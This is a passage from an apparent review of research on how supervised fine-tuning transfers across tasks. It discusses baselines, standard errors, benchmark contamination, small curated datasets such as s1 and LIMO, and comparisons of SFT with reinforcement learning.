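The GSM8K baseline is also low. Krishna and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, a base model a third the size of the fine-tuned ones, and it scored 14.11% with three worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Only the 3B models trained on MetaMath, Magicoder and Flipkart did better. Three examples in a prompt could therefore produce much of the smaller "transfer" to GSM8K. The team used the few-shot prompt only with the 1B model, so we don't know how much of the code gain would remain against a fair baseline.

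The team then applied principal component analysis, as Harada and colleagues did, to the full table plus a row for the few-shot 1B model. The first four components explained about 75% of the variance. The team named them reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers, although Flipkart fell into the reasoning group. But the first four components of a table of random numbers with eleven rows and ten columns, scaled in the same way, would explain roughly 80% of the variance on average, so the analysis gives no reason to believe in four underlying abilities.

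### Answer length

Krishna and colleagues attribute code's advantage over Goat partly to answer length. Goat's answers are very short, while Magicoder's are closer in length to worked GSM8K solutions. After fine-tuning on a dataset with long or short answers, the model tended to write answers of intermediate length on other tasks. A model trained to answer briefly has less room to work through a word problem.

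This explanation is plausible, but other rows of the table don't fit it well. Training on labels mostly left the length of written solutions unchanged. The toxicity data made them considerably longer, but raised GSM8K by 2.88 points, slightly less than the Amazon and IMDB reviews did. Magicoder and Goat also differ in much more than length, since programs spell out a sequence of steps and many Goat exercises are bare sums. To isolate length, researchers would have to train on long and short answers to the same problems.

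For the reviews, the team proposes that training on labels makes the model more sensitive to grammar, which helps it turn a word problem into the right operations. Gains were larger on problems with certain grammatical relations, such as a number that serves as the object of an operation. The team notes that the fine-tuned models were also less likely to stop before finishing an answer. That is a change in format, and comparing grammatical relations can't separate its effect from that of better reading.

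### Label balance

Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of label proportions by building a second Flipkart training set in which half the reviews were negative. The task stayed the same, but the score on IMDB, where half the reviews are also negative, fell from 77.15% to 57.80%. The model trained on the balanced set labelled too many film reviews negative. The researchers suggest that it had learned to use length as a shortcut, because negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer than positive ones, whereas length is a poor guide to sentiment on IMDB.

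Changing the label proportions moved the score on a closely related task by 19 points. The team reports that balancing also helped on the toxicity test, where the model scored 50.05% after training on balanced data and 39.10% after training on the original Flipkart data. However, the main results give 49.10% for the model trained on the original data. If 49.10% is correct, balancing raised the toxicity score by less than one point.

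### Does code help mathematics more than the reverse?

Krishna and colleagues describe the transfer between code and mathematics as asymmetric: +9.40 points from code to GSM8K, but −1.05 from MetaMath to code. Whether a change of this size means anything depends on the number of test questions. For a score $p$, written as a fraction, on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

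This is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Near 50%, it comes to 9.1 points on the 30 problems of one AIME paper and 2.2 on MATH500. To get the standard error of a difference, we add the squares of the two errors and take the root. For the fall from 21.55% to 20.50% on 2,000 code questions, that gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2155 \times 0.7845}{2000} + \frac{0.2050 \times 0.7950}{2000}} \approx 0.0129$$

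or 1.29 points. The fall is 0.8 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they treat a change as real. For the gain on GSM8K, $n$ is smaller, because its test set has only 1,319 questions, as *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) notes. The standard error is then 1.36 points, and the gain of 9.40 is almost seven times as large.

The formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. A question-by-question comparison would usually give a smaller error, so the fall could be real, but it amounts to only 21 answers in 2,000. The judge also compared each program with a reference program instead of running it, so it may have marked correct code wrong for being written differently.

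A fairer comparison leaves some asymmetry, but not much. MetaMath raised GSM8K by 35.18 points, whereas Magicoder raised its own test by just 7.83, so the code score had a smaller range in which to change. Code data produced 27% of the gain on GSM8K that mathematics data did. (The transferability index of Huan and colleagues relies on a similar ratio.) At the same rate, mathematics data would have raised the code score by 2.1 points. The actual result was 3.1 points below that, a little over two standard errors, and it comes from a single training run per dataset. The experiment is evidence that code training improves mathematics, subject to the reservation about the baseline, but it doesn't show that mathematics training harms programming.

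### Practice on the test's format

A model can also do better on a test because it has practised that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It breaks no rule, unlike training on the test questions themselves, and some developers now include instruction data in pretraining.

They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, split by whether training took place before or after November 2023. Because newer models often use more computation, the team fitted

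$$A = \alpha\,\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

to the scores, apart from random noise. $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is $\theta$, the newer models' lead at equal computation.

To adjust for differences in practice, the team gave every model the same extra training before each test. Models trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU, and on 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' lead disappeared.

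| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, in points | Size of gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. The clearest evidence comes from ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant lead on the usual form of these tests, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers. When the team instead listed the options and asked for a choice, newer models led by more than 11 points. The content was the same, so the newer models were better at multiple choice rather than at science or commonsense. Any SFT dataset that contains multiple-choice questions could raise scores on many benchmarks in the same way, which would look like broad transfer.

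The conclusion is weaker for GSM8K because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as format. Equal scores after that training don't prove that the earlier lead came only from familiarity.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, adjusted models by applying RL with one solved example. They then continued RL on the test questions without their answers, rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. In published results, further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. After the adjustment, the gap almost vanished. One exception was the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned by SFT from a much stronger model's solutions and stayed ahead.

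Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. To check for overfitting, they adjusted models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and the results were almost the same. This check can't rule out that the base model memorised the questions during pretraining, in which case the adjustment may help it recall the answers in both halves.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

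Many transfer studies use Qwen models, whose pretraining data included some common test questions. Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and seeing whether they completed the rest word for word.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% |
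| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete MATH500 problems. This pattern affects the work by Ren and colleagues described earlier, because they tested Qwen3-14B-Base on both MATH500 and AIME 2024.

A model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it has never seen. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested this with seven models and 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. Given 60% of the text, no model completed any problem exactly. Given 80%, models succeeded 8.6% of the time, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. The results of Wu and colleagues at 60% therefore stand. After discounting completions that other model families could also produce, Anand still found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 11.4% of MATH500, compared with at most 1.6% for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

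A test that finds no contamination proves less than one that does. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models come from Qwen2.5-Math, yet they completed almost nothing that other families could not. Further training can apparently hide word-for-word recall, possibly without removing the benefit of having seen the problems. Tests also disagree about which families are contaminated. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score on MATH of 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, against about 15% for an older comparison model. It also reports signs of GSM8K in the pretraining data of both, so switching from Qwen to Llama does not guarantee an uncontaminated model.

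Contamination can shrink a measured transfer gain as well as inflate it. A base model that already answers test questions from memory has less left to gain, but training can also make memorised answers easier to produce. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answers, and its MATH500 score still rose noticeably. Part of the rise came from adapting to the chat template. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards brought reliable improvement, but random rewards did not.

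### Controls

A few-shot baseline is the easiest safeguard against mistaking a change in answer format for a gain in skill. Researchers can give the base model several solved examples, with and without the chat template, and compare the fine-tuned model's score with the base model's best score. They should also report how often the grader finds no answer in each model's output.

Format-only training data keeps the layout and length of the examples but removes what they are supposed to teach. Krishna and colleagues made such data by giving Amazon reviews wrong ratings. The resulting model scored 4.02% on GSM8K, against 3.34% with correct ratings, so correct ratings brought no benefit. This evidence is weak, however, because the paper's main results give 12.97% for training on Amazon reviews, which is above the base model's 9.78%, while 3.34% is below it. Waheed and colleagues provide better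 evidence from training on damaged programs. Even edits that kept the layout tended to lower scores, which suggests that code teaches something beyond the format of an answer.

Fresh test items guard against memorisation. AIME 2026 took place in February 2026, after every model that Anand tested had been released, but its 30 problems are enough to detect only very large changes. Rewriting an existing benchmark keeps the number of questions high. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, models whose pretraining data included MATH test problems lost their whole advantage when the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers.

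Both training and testing need to be repeated with several random seeds. Repeating the training shows how much results vary under the same recipe, as in the Greek experiment, where the gap was more than seven points. Repeating the test is necessary because models usually pick their words partly at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the worst instability on tests of 30 or 40 problems. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the answers, but a test of 30 problems is still a small sample of mathematics.

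Testing on more questions makes smaller gains detectable. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) pools twelve reasoning benchmarks, which reduces the standard error of the average to about 0.4 points. One SFT model's gain of 2.9 points, too small to detect on HumanEval, is almost five standard errors on the pooled average. Improvements from SFT also held up across benchmarks when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions.

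## How few examples does it take before unseen tasks improve?

Scores on unseen tasks with short answers can rise after about 160 training examples. On competition mathematics, training on 400 to 1,000 examples has produced large gains, mostly in models already pretrained on a lot of mathematics. In both cases, some of the improvement probably comes from learning to give a complete answer in the expected form.

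### The first 160 examples

He and colleagues, who argued that tasks are the wrong unit of analysis, also measured how early in training performance on unseen tasks improves. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on three collections of instruction data, saved a checkpoint every ten steps and tested each one on unseen tasks. Each step used 16 examples, so the checkpoints are 160 examples apart.

| Collection | Training tasks | Training examples | Unseen tasks |
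|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions V2 (NIV2) | 746 | 74,317 | 119 |
| P3, the data behind T0 | 284 | 28,372 | 123 |
| Flan-mini | 1,600 | 28,751 | 225 |

On NIV2, the team scored the model's answers against reference answers using ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which measure shared words, and exact match, which ignores only differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. All three scores rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first ten steps. The loss on unseen tasks reached its lowest point in fewer than 50 steps on all three collections. Fifty steps cover 800 examples, less than 3% of the data in P3 and Flan-mini.

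*The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the same paper, reports that the scores come from only 120 test examples. A rise of 20 points is still more than three standard errors. The revised version also reports that the NIV2 prompts include two worked examples, so these tests are not zero-shot in the sense used for FLAN.

One NIV2 task asks whether a legal sentence is "overruling" or "non-overruling". A base model that gave the right label and then kept writing would fail exact match and lose points on ROUGE-L, so learning to stop could produce much of the jump. Learning to stop would not explain the rise in ROUGE-1, which the paper defines as the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output, because extra text does not lower that share. The model probably also began to use the permitted labels more often, which is closer to learning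 the form of an answer than to learning law.

### Loss as a measure of transfer

He and colleagues prefer loss to the other measures for tracking transfer. Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so gradual progress can look like a sudden improvement. ROUGE gives a low score to a correct answer worded differently from the reference. Scores on both also fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

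The team also tried a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. It rated answers to NIV2 tasks much higher than answers to tasks in the other two collections, and its ratings of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Loss gave smoother curves that were easier to compare across collections.

These are good reasons to use loss for timing, but the loss minimum before step 50 doesn't show that accuracy also peaked there, because a model can lower its loss by matching the phrasing of the reference answers. Researchers have since looked for an equally early change in how the model uses its attention heads.

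### Similar examples and sudden drops

To find out why so few examples have such an effect, He and colleagues changed the order of the Flan-mini data. The loss curves were similar whether they shuffled the data or took one example from each task in turn. When they trained on one task at a time, training reached about eight new tasks every ten steps, and the loss on some unseen tasks dropped suddenly, in three cases at steps 150, 400 and 450.

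Some drops occurred when the model trained on an example that closely resembled a test example. But the team used at most five test examples per unseen task, and in at least one task the drop disappeared when they drew a different sample. The drops are therefore evidence that certain training examples help with certain test examples, not that the model suddenly learns a whole task.

To sort the training data by similarity, the team first used an embedding model, which turns each example's instruction and answer into a list of 384 numbers. The distance between two examples is the cosine similarity of their lists with a minus sign, so a lower number means a closer match. For training example $i$, the weighted similarity distance is

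$$\mathrm{WSD}_i = w_{\mathrm{avg}}\,\mathrm{AD}_i + w_{\mathrm{min}}\,\mathrm{MD}_i$$

where $\mathrm{AD}_i$ is its average distance from all the test examples and $\mathrm{MD}_i$ its distance from the nearest one. The team set $w_{\mathrm{avg}}$ to 1 and chose $w_{\mathrm{min}}$ so that the two terms had about the same magnitude.

Suppose there are three test examples and $w_{\mathrm{min}}$ is 0.5. A training example with similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 has an average distance of −0.4 and a minimum distance of −0.8, which gives a WSD of −0.8. A second training example, with a similarity of 0.4 to all three, has the same average distance but a WSD of −0.6. It counts as farther away because it doesn't closely match any single test example.

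As the first section described, the loss fell fastest when training started with the nearest examples and slowest when it started with the farthest, with random order in between. Sorting individual examples also worked better than sorting whole tasks by their average position, which supports the team's view that task labels hide useful differences.

WSD has a weakness, though. The average ignores how the test examples are spread out, and the minimum can depend on a single test example that happens to be close to everything. The team therefore devised a test-centred ordering:

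1. For each test example, find the nearest training example that is still available.
2. Put these training examples together as one round and remove them from the pool.
3. Repeat until the pool is empty.

Training on the rounds in this order lowered the loss faster and further than random order did, and the reverse order did worst. The same was true of ShareGPT and No Robots, two chat datasets without task labels.

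Comparing orders is an imperfect test of similarity because the learning rate shrank during each run, so early examples tended to change the model more, whatever their content. In a better test, the team trained separate models on different groups of five rounds. With later groups, the loss fell more slowly and its minimum was generally higher.

The team also compared a run on dissimilar examples alone with one that switched to similar examples halfway through. The two losses stayed close until the switch, at about step 950, when the second run's loss fell further. Similar examples can therefore help late in training as well as early.

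### Is the transfer "not truly zero-shot"?

He and colleagues conclude that the model's generalisation is not truly zero-shot, because it depends on how closely the training data resembles the test data. Their experiments provide evidence of this dependence, at least for loss in one model. They acknowledge making only a few runs.

The results do not rule out real transfer to new tasks. The team split the Flan-mini tasks at random, so closely related tasks could end up on both sides of the split. FLAN's developers had held out whole clusters of tasks to prevent this. Even the less similar groups of examples lowered the loss, though more slowly.

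It is also unclear what kind of similarity matters. The embeddings combine instruction and answer, so two examples can be close because they share a subject, a style of instruction or an answer format. Training on a multiple-choice question about paraphrases might help the model answer one about films mainly because both answers are a number in brackets.

Harada and colleagues found almost no relation between a dataset's similarity to a benchmark and the resulting gain (a correlation of 0.11, not significant). This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding based on single examples and loss, because they compared whole datasets and benchmark scores. But it is a reason not to assume that the most similar dataset will improve accuracy the most.

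### 1,000 examples against 20,000

Harada and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size on three of their models, OLMo, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp, keeping the learning rate constant to isolate it. Training on twenty times as many examples did not consistently improve accuracy.

On the team's t-SNE map of models, those trained on 20,000 examples lay near the outer edge more often. The team suggests that larger training sets can pull a model away from its best state. The map is weak evidence for this, and the accuracy scores are more informative, because t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances.

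Full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples still takes about 310 steps, with ten passes over the data in batches of 32. The result therefore suggests that a model can do without many different examples, but it doesn't show that seeing 1,000 examples once is enough.

Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on hard mathematics, while LoRA did slightly better on average on open-ended questions. The LoRA runs used a fifth of the learning rate of full fine-tuning and batches four times as large, so they took about a quarter as many steps. The team chose these settings by comparing results on MMLU and a chat benchmark in trials on Llama 3 8B. Different settings might have narrowed the gap in mathematics.

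### s1 and LIMO

In early 2025, two groups reported that fine-tuning on about 1,000 long worked solutions that included frequent checks could greatly improve a model at competition mathematics. Both groups started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write the solutions. They discarded questions with formatting problems and most of those that the starting model or its 7-billion-parameter version could already answer. They kept 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, most with long solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

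In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817 mathematics problems selected from a pool of tens of millions. They kept problems that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve, and chose solutions with long explanations of the difficult steps and frequent checks of the results.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, as measured for s1 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
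| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Starting model, as measured for LIMO | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |

The s1 team also reports 56.7% on AIME, but they got that score by intervening during the test. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their program blocked the ending and added the word "Wait". The table leaves this score out to show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

s1 and LIMO started from the same model but measured its AIME score at 26.7% and 16.5%, respectively. LIMO's gain would be 30 points instead of 41 if measured from s1's baseline. s1 generated one answer per problem, always taking the most probable next token, while LIMO sampled 16 answers per problem with some randomness and averaged the results. Such choices matter on a test of 30 problems. s1's gain on AIME is seven more problems solved, or about 1.9 standard errors, while its gain on MATH500 is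 more than four standard errors.

LIMO's abstract gives an average improvement of 40.5 points across ten benchmarks, compared with the same starting model trained on 100,000 NuminaMath examples. That training made the starting model worse, and LIMO's average gain over the starting model itself was 22.9 points. Ye and colleagues also graded LIMO leniently when its output ended in repetition, by extracting the most likely final answer from the text.

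LIMO's gain of almost 19 points on GPQA is the best evidence in these papers for transfer to another subject, since its training problems were mathematical. The s1 training set included science questions, so its smaller gain on GPQA is less relevant. LIMO gained less than four points on Minerva, which includes undergraduate science problems. It also improved on four sets of mathematics problems in Chinese, although its training data contained no Chinese problems.

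### How much depends on choosing the examples?

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their selection with 1,000 random examples and with the full pool. For this comparison, they capped the length of the model's reasoning and made it answer when it reached the cap, which changes some scores slightly.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
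| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The full pool showed no clear advantage over the selected set. On AIME, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to +20.0 points, so the test could easily have missed a useful gain. On MATH500, the random examples produced a gain of 6.6 points, compared with 9 for the selected ones. Careful selection seems to matter more on hard problems.

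Ye and colleagues also found that the choice of training examples affected AIME scores. They trained the model on three sets of 500 problems of increasing difficulty, all with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. AIME 2024 scores varied by 16 points depending on the problem set, and the highest was 51.5%. In another experiment, they kept 500 problems fixed and varied the solutions. Training on the clearest, most thoroughly checked solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the most abbreviated ones.

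### What the starting model already had

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model could already reason after pretraining, and that their examples only activated this ability. This resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mainly brings out what pretraining has taught. Ye and colleagues make a similar argument. To test it, they trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO data. This model has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code.

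The older model scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500. Its knowledge therefore seems to limit how much 817 examples can help. But the paper doesn't give the older model's scores before this training, so we can't tell how much it improved. The two models may also differ in the training they received after pretraining.

The starting model may also have memorised test questions, since smaller Qwen2.5 models show signs of contamination. GAIR-NLP's public project page, *LIMO* (2025), reports 44.6% on AIME 2025, which took place after the starting model's release, so recall of the questions from pretraining can't explain the score. But without the starting model's score on the same exam, we can't tell how much fine-tuning improved it.

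Other groups have had mixed results with LIMO's data. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), one model averaged 3.3% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams after training on it, the same as after training on lower-quality data. On MATH problems, LIMO's data was better by almost 15 points. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), among Qwen2.5-3B models trained on 600 or 800 LIMO examples, checkpoints with similar benchmark scores differed greatly in how well they recovered from misleading reasoning. Models trained on 8,000 or more examples were much more consistent. A review, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), concludes that the smallest SFT sets work best on larger models.

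### Fewer examples, more passes

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested small datasets on newer base models. They allowed each model 51,200 updates of one example each and varied the number of different examples. The data covered mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

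| Different examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

A single pass over the largest set did worst for all three models, even though the team had chosen the learning rate that worked best for that condition. Too many passes over a small set also hurt, especially in the smallest model. In a separate experiment on mathematics data, Olmo3-7B scored 24.5% after 32 passes over 200 examples and 10.6% after one pass over 6,400.

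### Finishing an answer and solving a harder problem

Much of the benefit of repetition came from the model finishing more of its answers, since an unfinished answer scores zero. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers after one pass, against about 89% after 32 passes. Dividing accuracy by these rates suggests that about 70% of the finished answers were right after one pass and about 44% after 32. The model probably finished mainly the easier problems at first, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it got worse at mathematics.

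A model can gain more on some tests than on others just by finishing its answers. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on correct mathematics solutions alone, it scored 3.0% on GPQA after one pass over 6,400 examples and 23.4% after 16 passes over 400. The higher score is only about the level of guessing, so it is weak evidence of transfer from mathematics to science.

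In the same experiment, the AIME 2024 score rose from 13.3% to 37.3%. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing would almost never succeed, and the model must have worked out most of its correct answers. Before fine-tuning, it may have been able to solve some of these problems but failed to finish its answers.

Training on solutions can help even when they are wrong. Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after 16 passes over only solutions with wrong final answers, slightly more than with correct ones. In the s1 training set, only 53.6% of the solutions were correct. The models seem to learn how to work through problems more than they learn particular facts, though Kopiczko and colleagues note that the wrong solutions may come from harder and therefore more useful problems.

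How long a model takes to learn the expected form of answer depends on the form. LLaMA-2-7B needed about 160 examples to improve at short answers, while Olmo3-7B needed thousands of updates before it reliably finished long solutions. During training on long solutions, scores on other subjects can also fall and then recover, so results from an early checkpoint may be misleading.

Muennighoff and colleagues had s1's starting model answer each question up to 64 times and took its most common answer, but it still could not match s1. This suggests that fine-tuning did more than make answers tidier, and that s1's longer reasoning found answers the starting model did not reach consistently. The experiment doesn't show whether the starting model sometimes found them, because a correct answer that appeared only a few times in 64 attempts would be outnumbered by a more common wrong one.

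## Does supervised fine-tuning transfer less than reinforcement learning?

In most direct comparisons, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) transfers less than reinforcement learning (RL), mainly because models lose more of their other abilities during SFT. The gap shrinks, and sometimes reverses, when the SFT data has varied prompts and written reasoning, or when its text is close to what the model would write itself. It is less clear whether RL also gives a model more new ability outside its training subject.

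### New rules for a familiar task

The best-known version of the claim is the title of a paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open Meta model that reads text and images, on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

One task was the card game from the first section, in which the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to name its turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but the test required relative directions, such as "slightly left".

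Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already gone through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The scores below are the percentages of card games solved and of individual navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Test under the new rule | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text only | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
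| Card game, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT lowered all four scores and RL raised them, though by only about three points in the card game. Part of that gain came from training that let the model revise its formula after the verifier rejected it. In a separate comparison, RL improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts per game, but by only 0.48 points with a single attempt.

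The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large for a loss of spatial ability to explain, because a model choosing at random among the few permitted moves would score higher. The SFT model was more likely still naming turns the way it had learned to.

Other tests kept the rules the same but changed the visual input. Training on black cards lowered the score on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7% with SFT and raised it to 41.2% with RL. Training on routes in New York lowered the success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 11.1% with SFT and raised it to 77.8% with RL.

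In the image version of the card game, SFT also failed to match RL under the training rule, and ten more runs with different settings didn't fix this. Chu and colleagues suspect that training concentrated on the reasoning tokens because they outnumber the tokens that name the cards and the SFT loss gives every answer token the same weight.

Every RL run on the card game failed without SFT first, because the base model's long, rambling answers rarely earned a reward. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reviews other research showing that RL can recover abilities lost during SFT, so the outcome may depend on how much SFT the model has had.

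### Varied prompts and written reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the failure to generalize to training prompts that never change. If every prompt states the same rule, the model can ignore that part of the prompt without raising its loss.

They used the card game again and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 card problems or 3,981 Sokoban moves, at first using answers without reasoning. They then tested the models on Sokoban with the moves renamed, for instance with 1 for up and 2 for down.

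To check their explanation, the team built a fake version of the test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. Qwen scored 98% on the training task, 0% on the renamed moves and 93% on the fake version, so it played well but ignored the new names. Llama showed the same pattern on both tasks. Qwen's results on the card game don't fit this explanation, because it scored 23% when face cards counted as 5 and only 1% on the fake version.

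The team then tried two changes to the data. They varied the prompts by assigning random words to the four Sokoban moves and different values to the face cards. They also added chains of thought to the answers. These are the results for Qwen, in percent:

| Training | Sokoban: training task | Sokoban: numbered moves | Sokoban: two boxes | Cards: training rule | Cards: faces count as 5 | Cards: 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
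|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 35 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 33 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100 | 80 | 57 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, both changes | 100 | 98 | 58 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 36 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves, but under the rule change that Chu and colleagues used, they raised the score only from 6% to 7%. That rule also introduces numbers above 10, which never appeared in the training games. The written reasoning raised the score to 86%. Fixed prompts therefore explain only part of the original result.

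With both changes, SFT beat RL on every test in the table. But three features of the experiment favour SFT. The chains of thought came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same task, so the SFT models were trained on methods that RL had helped produce. Some RL runs were also weak. Llama reached only 43% on the Sokoban training task with RL, against 99% with SFT. Finally, the team reported each model's best checkpoint, chosen by average test score, so the results don't show any later collapse.

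The experiment addresses only part of the original claim. It had no images, so the results on red cards and foreign cities remain unexplained. All of its tests were variants of the training task, so they don't show whether SFT on one subject helps or harms another.

### The same mathematics problems with SFT and RL

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 released reasoning models. Those trained with RL kept or improved their scores outside mathematics more often than those trained with SFT. But the models' developers had used different training data, so the team also ran the controlled test described in the first section, with about 47,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3-14B-Base.

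They trained two SFT models on solutions written by a teacher model, Qwen3-32B. For one, the teacher wrote in thinking mode, which produces long reasoning before the answer. For the other, it wrote with thinking switched off. The scores are percentages.

| Group | Benchmark | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
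| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| | HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
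| | MC-TACO (commonsense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| | HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

SFT with thinking came close to RL on most of the mathematics tests. The gaps on the two AIME papers are about one problem or less, and the gap on MATH500 is 1.3 standard errors. The two methods also produced similar gains on science and planning. They differed where SFT lowered the score, especially on code and the non-reasoning tests.

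The commonsense result depends heavily on whether the training solutions include thinking. The MC-TACO score fell by 29.5 points after SFT with thinking, but by only 1.6 points after SFT without it. SFT alone therefore doesn't explain the large loss, which appeared only when the model learned to reason at length. However, the model trained without thinking also learned much less mathematics.

Some of the losses may come from answers in the wrong format. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the grader rarely found a usable answer, not that the model had become that bad at spotting invented facts. The base model also scored below guessing, at 35.7%.

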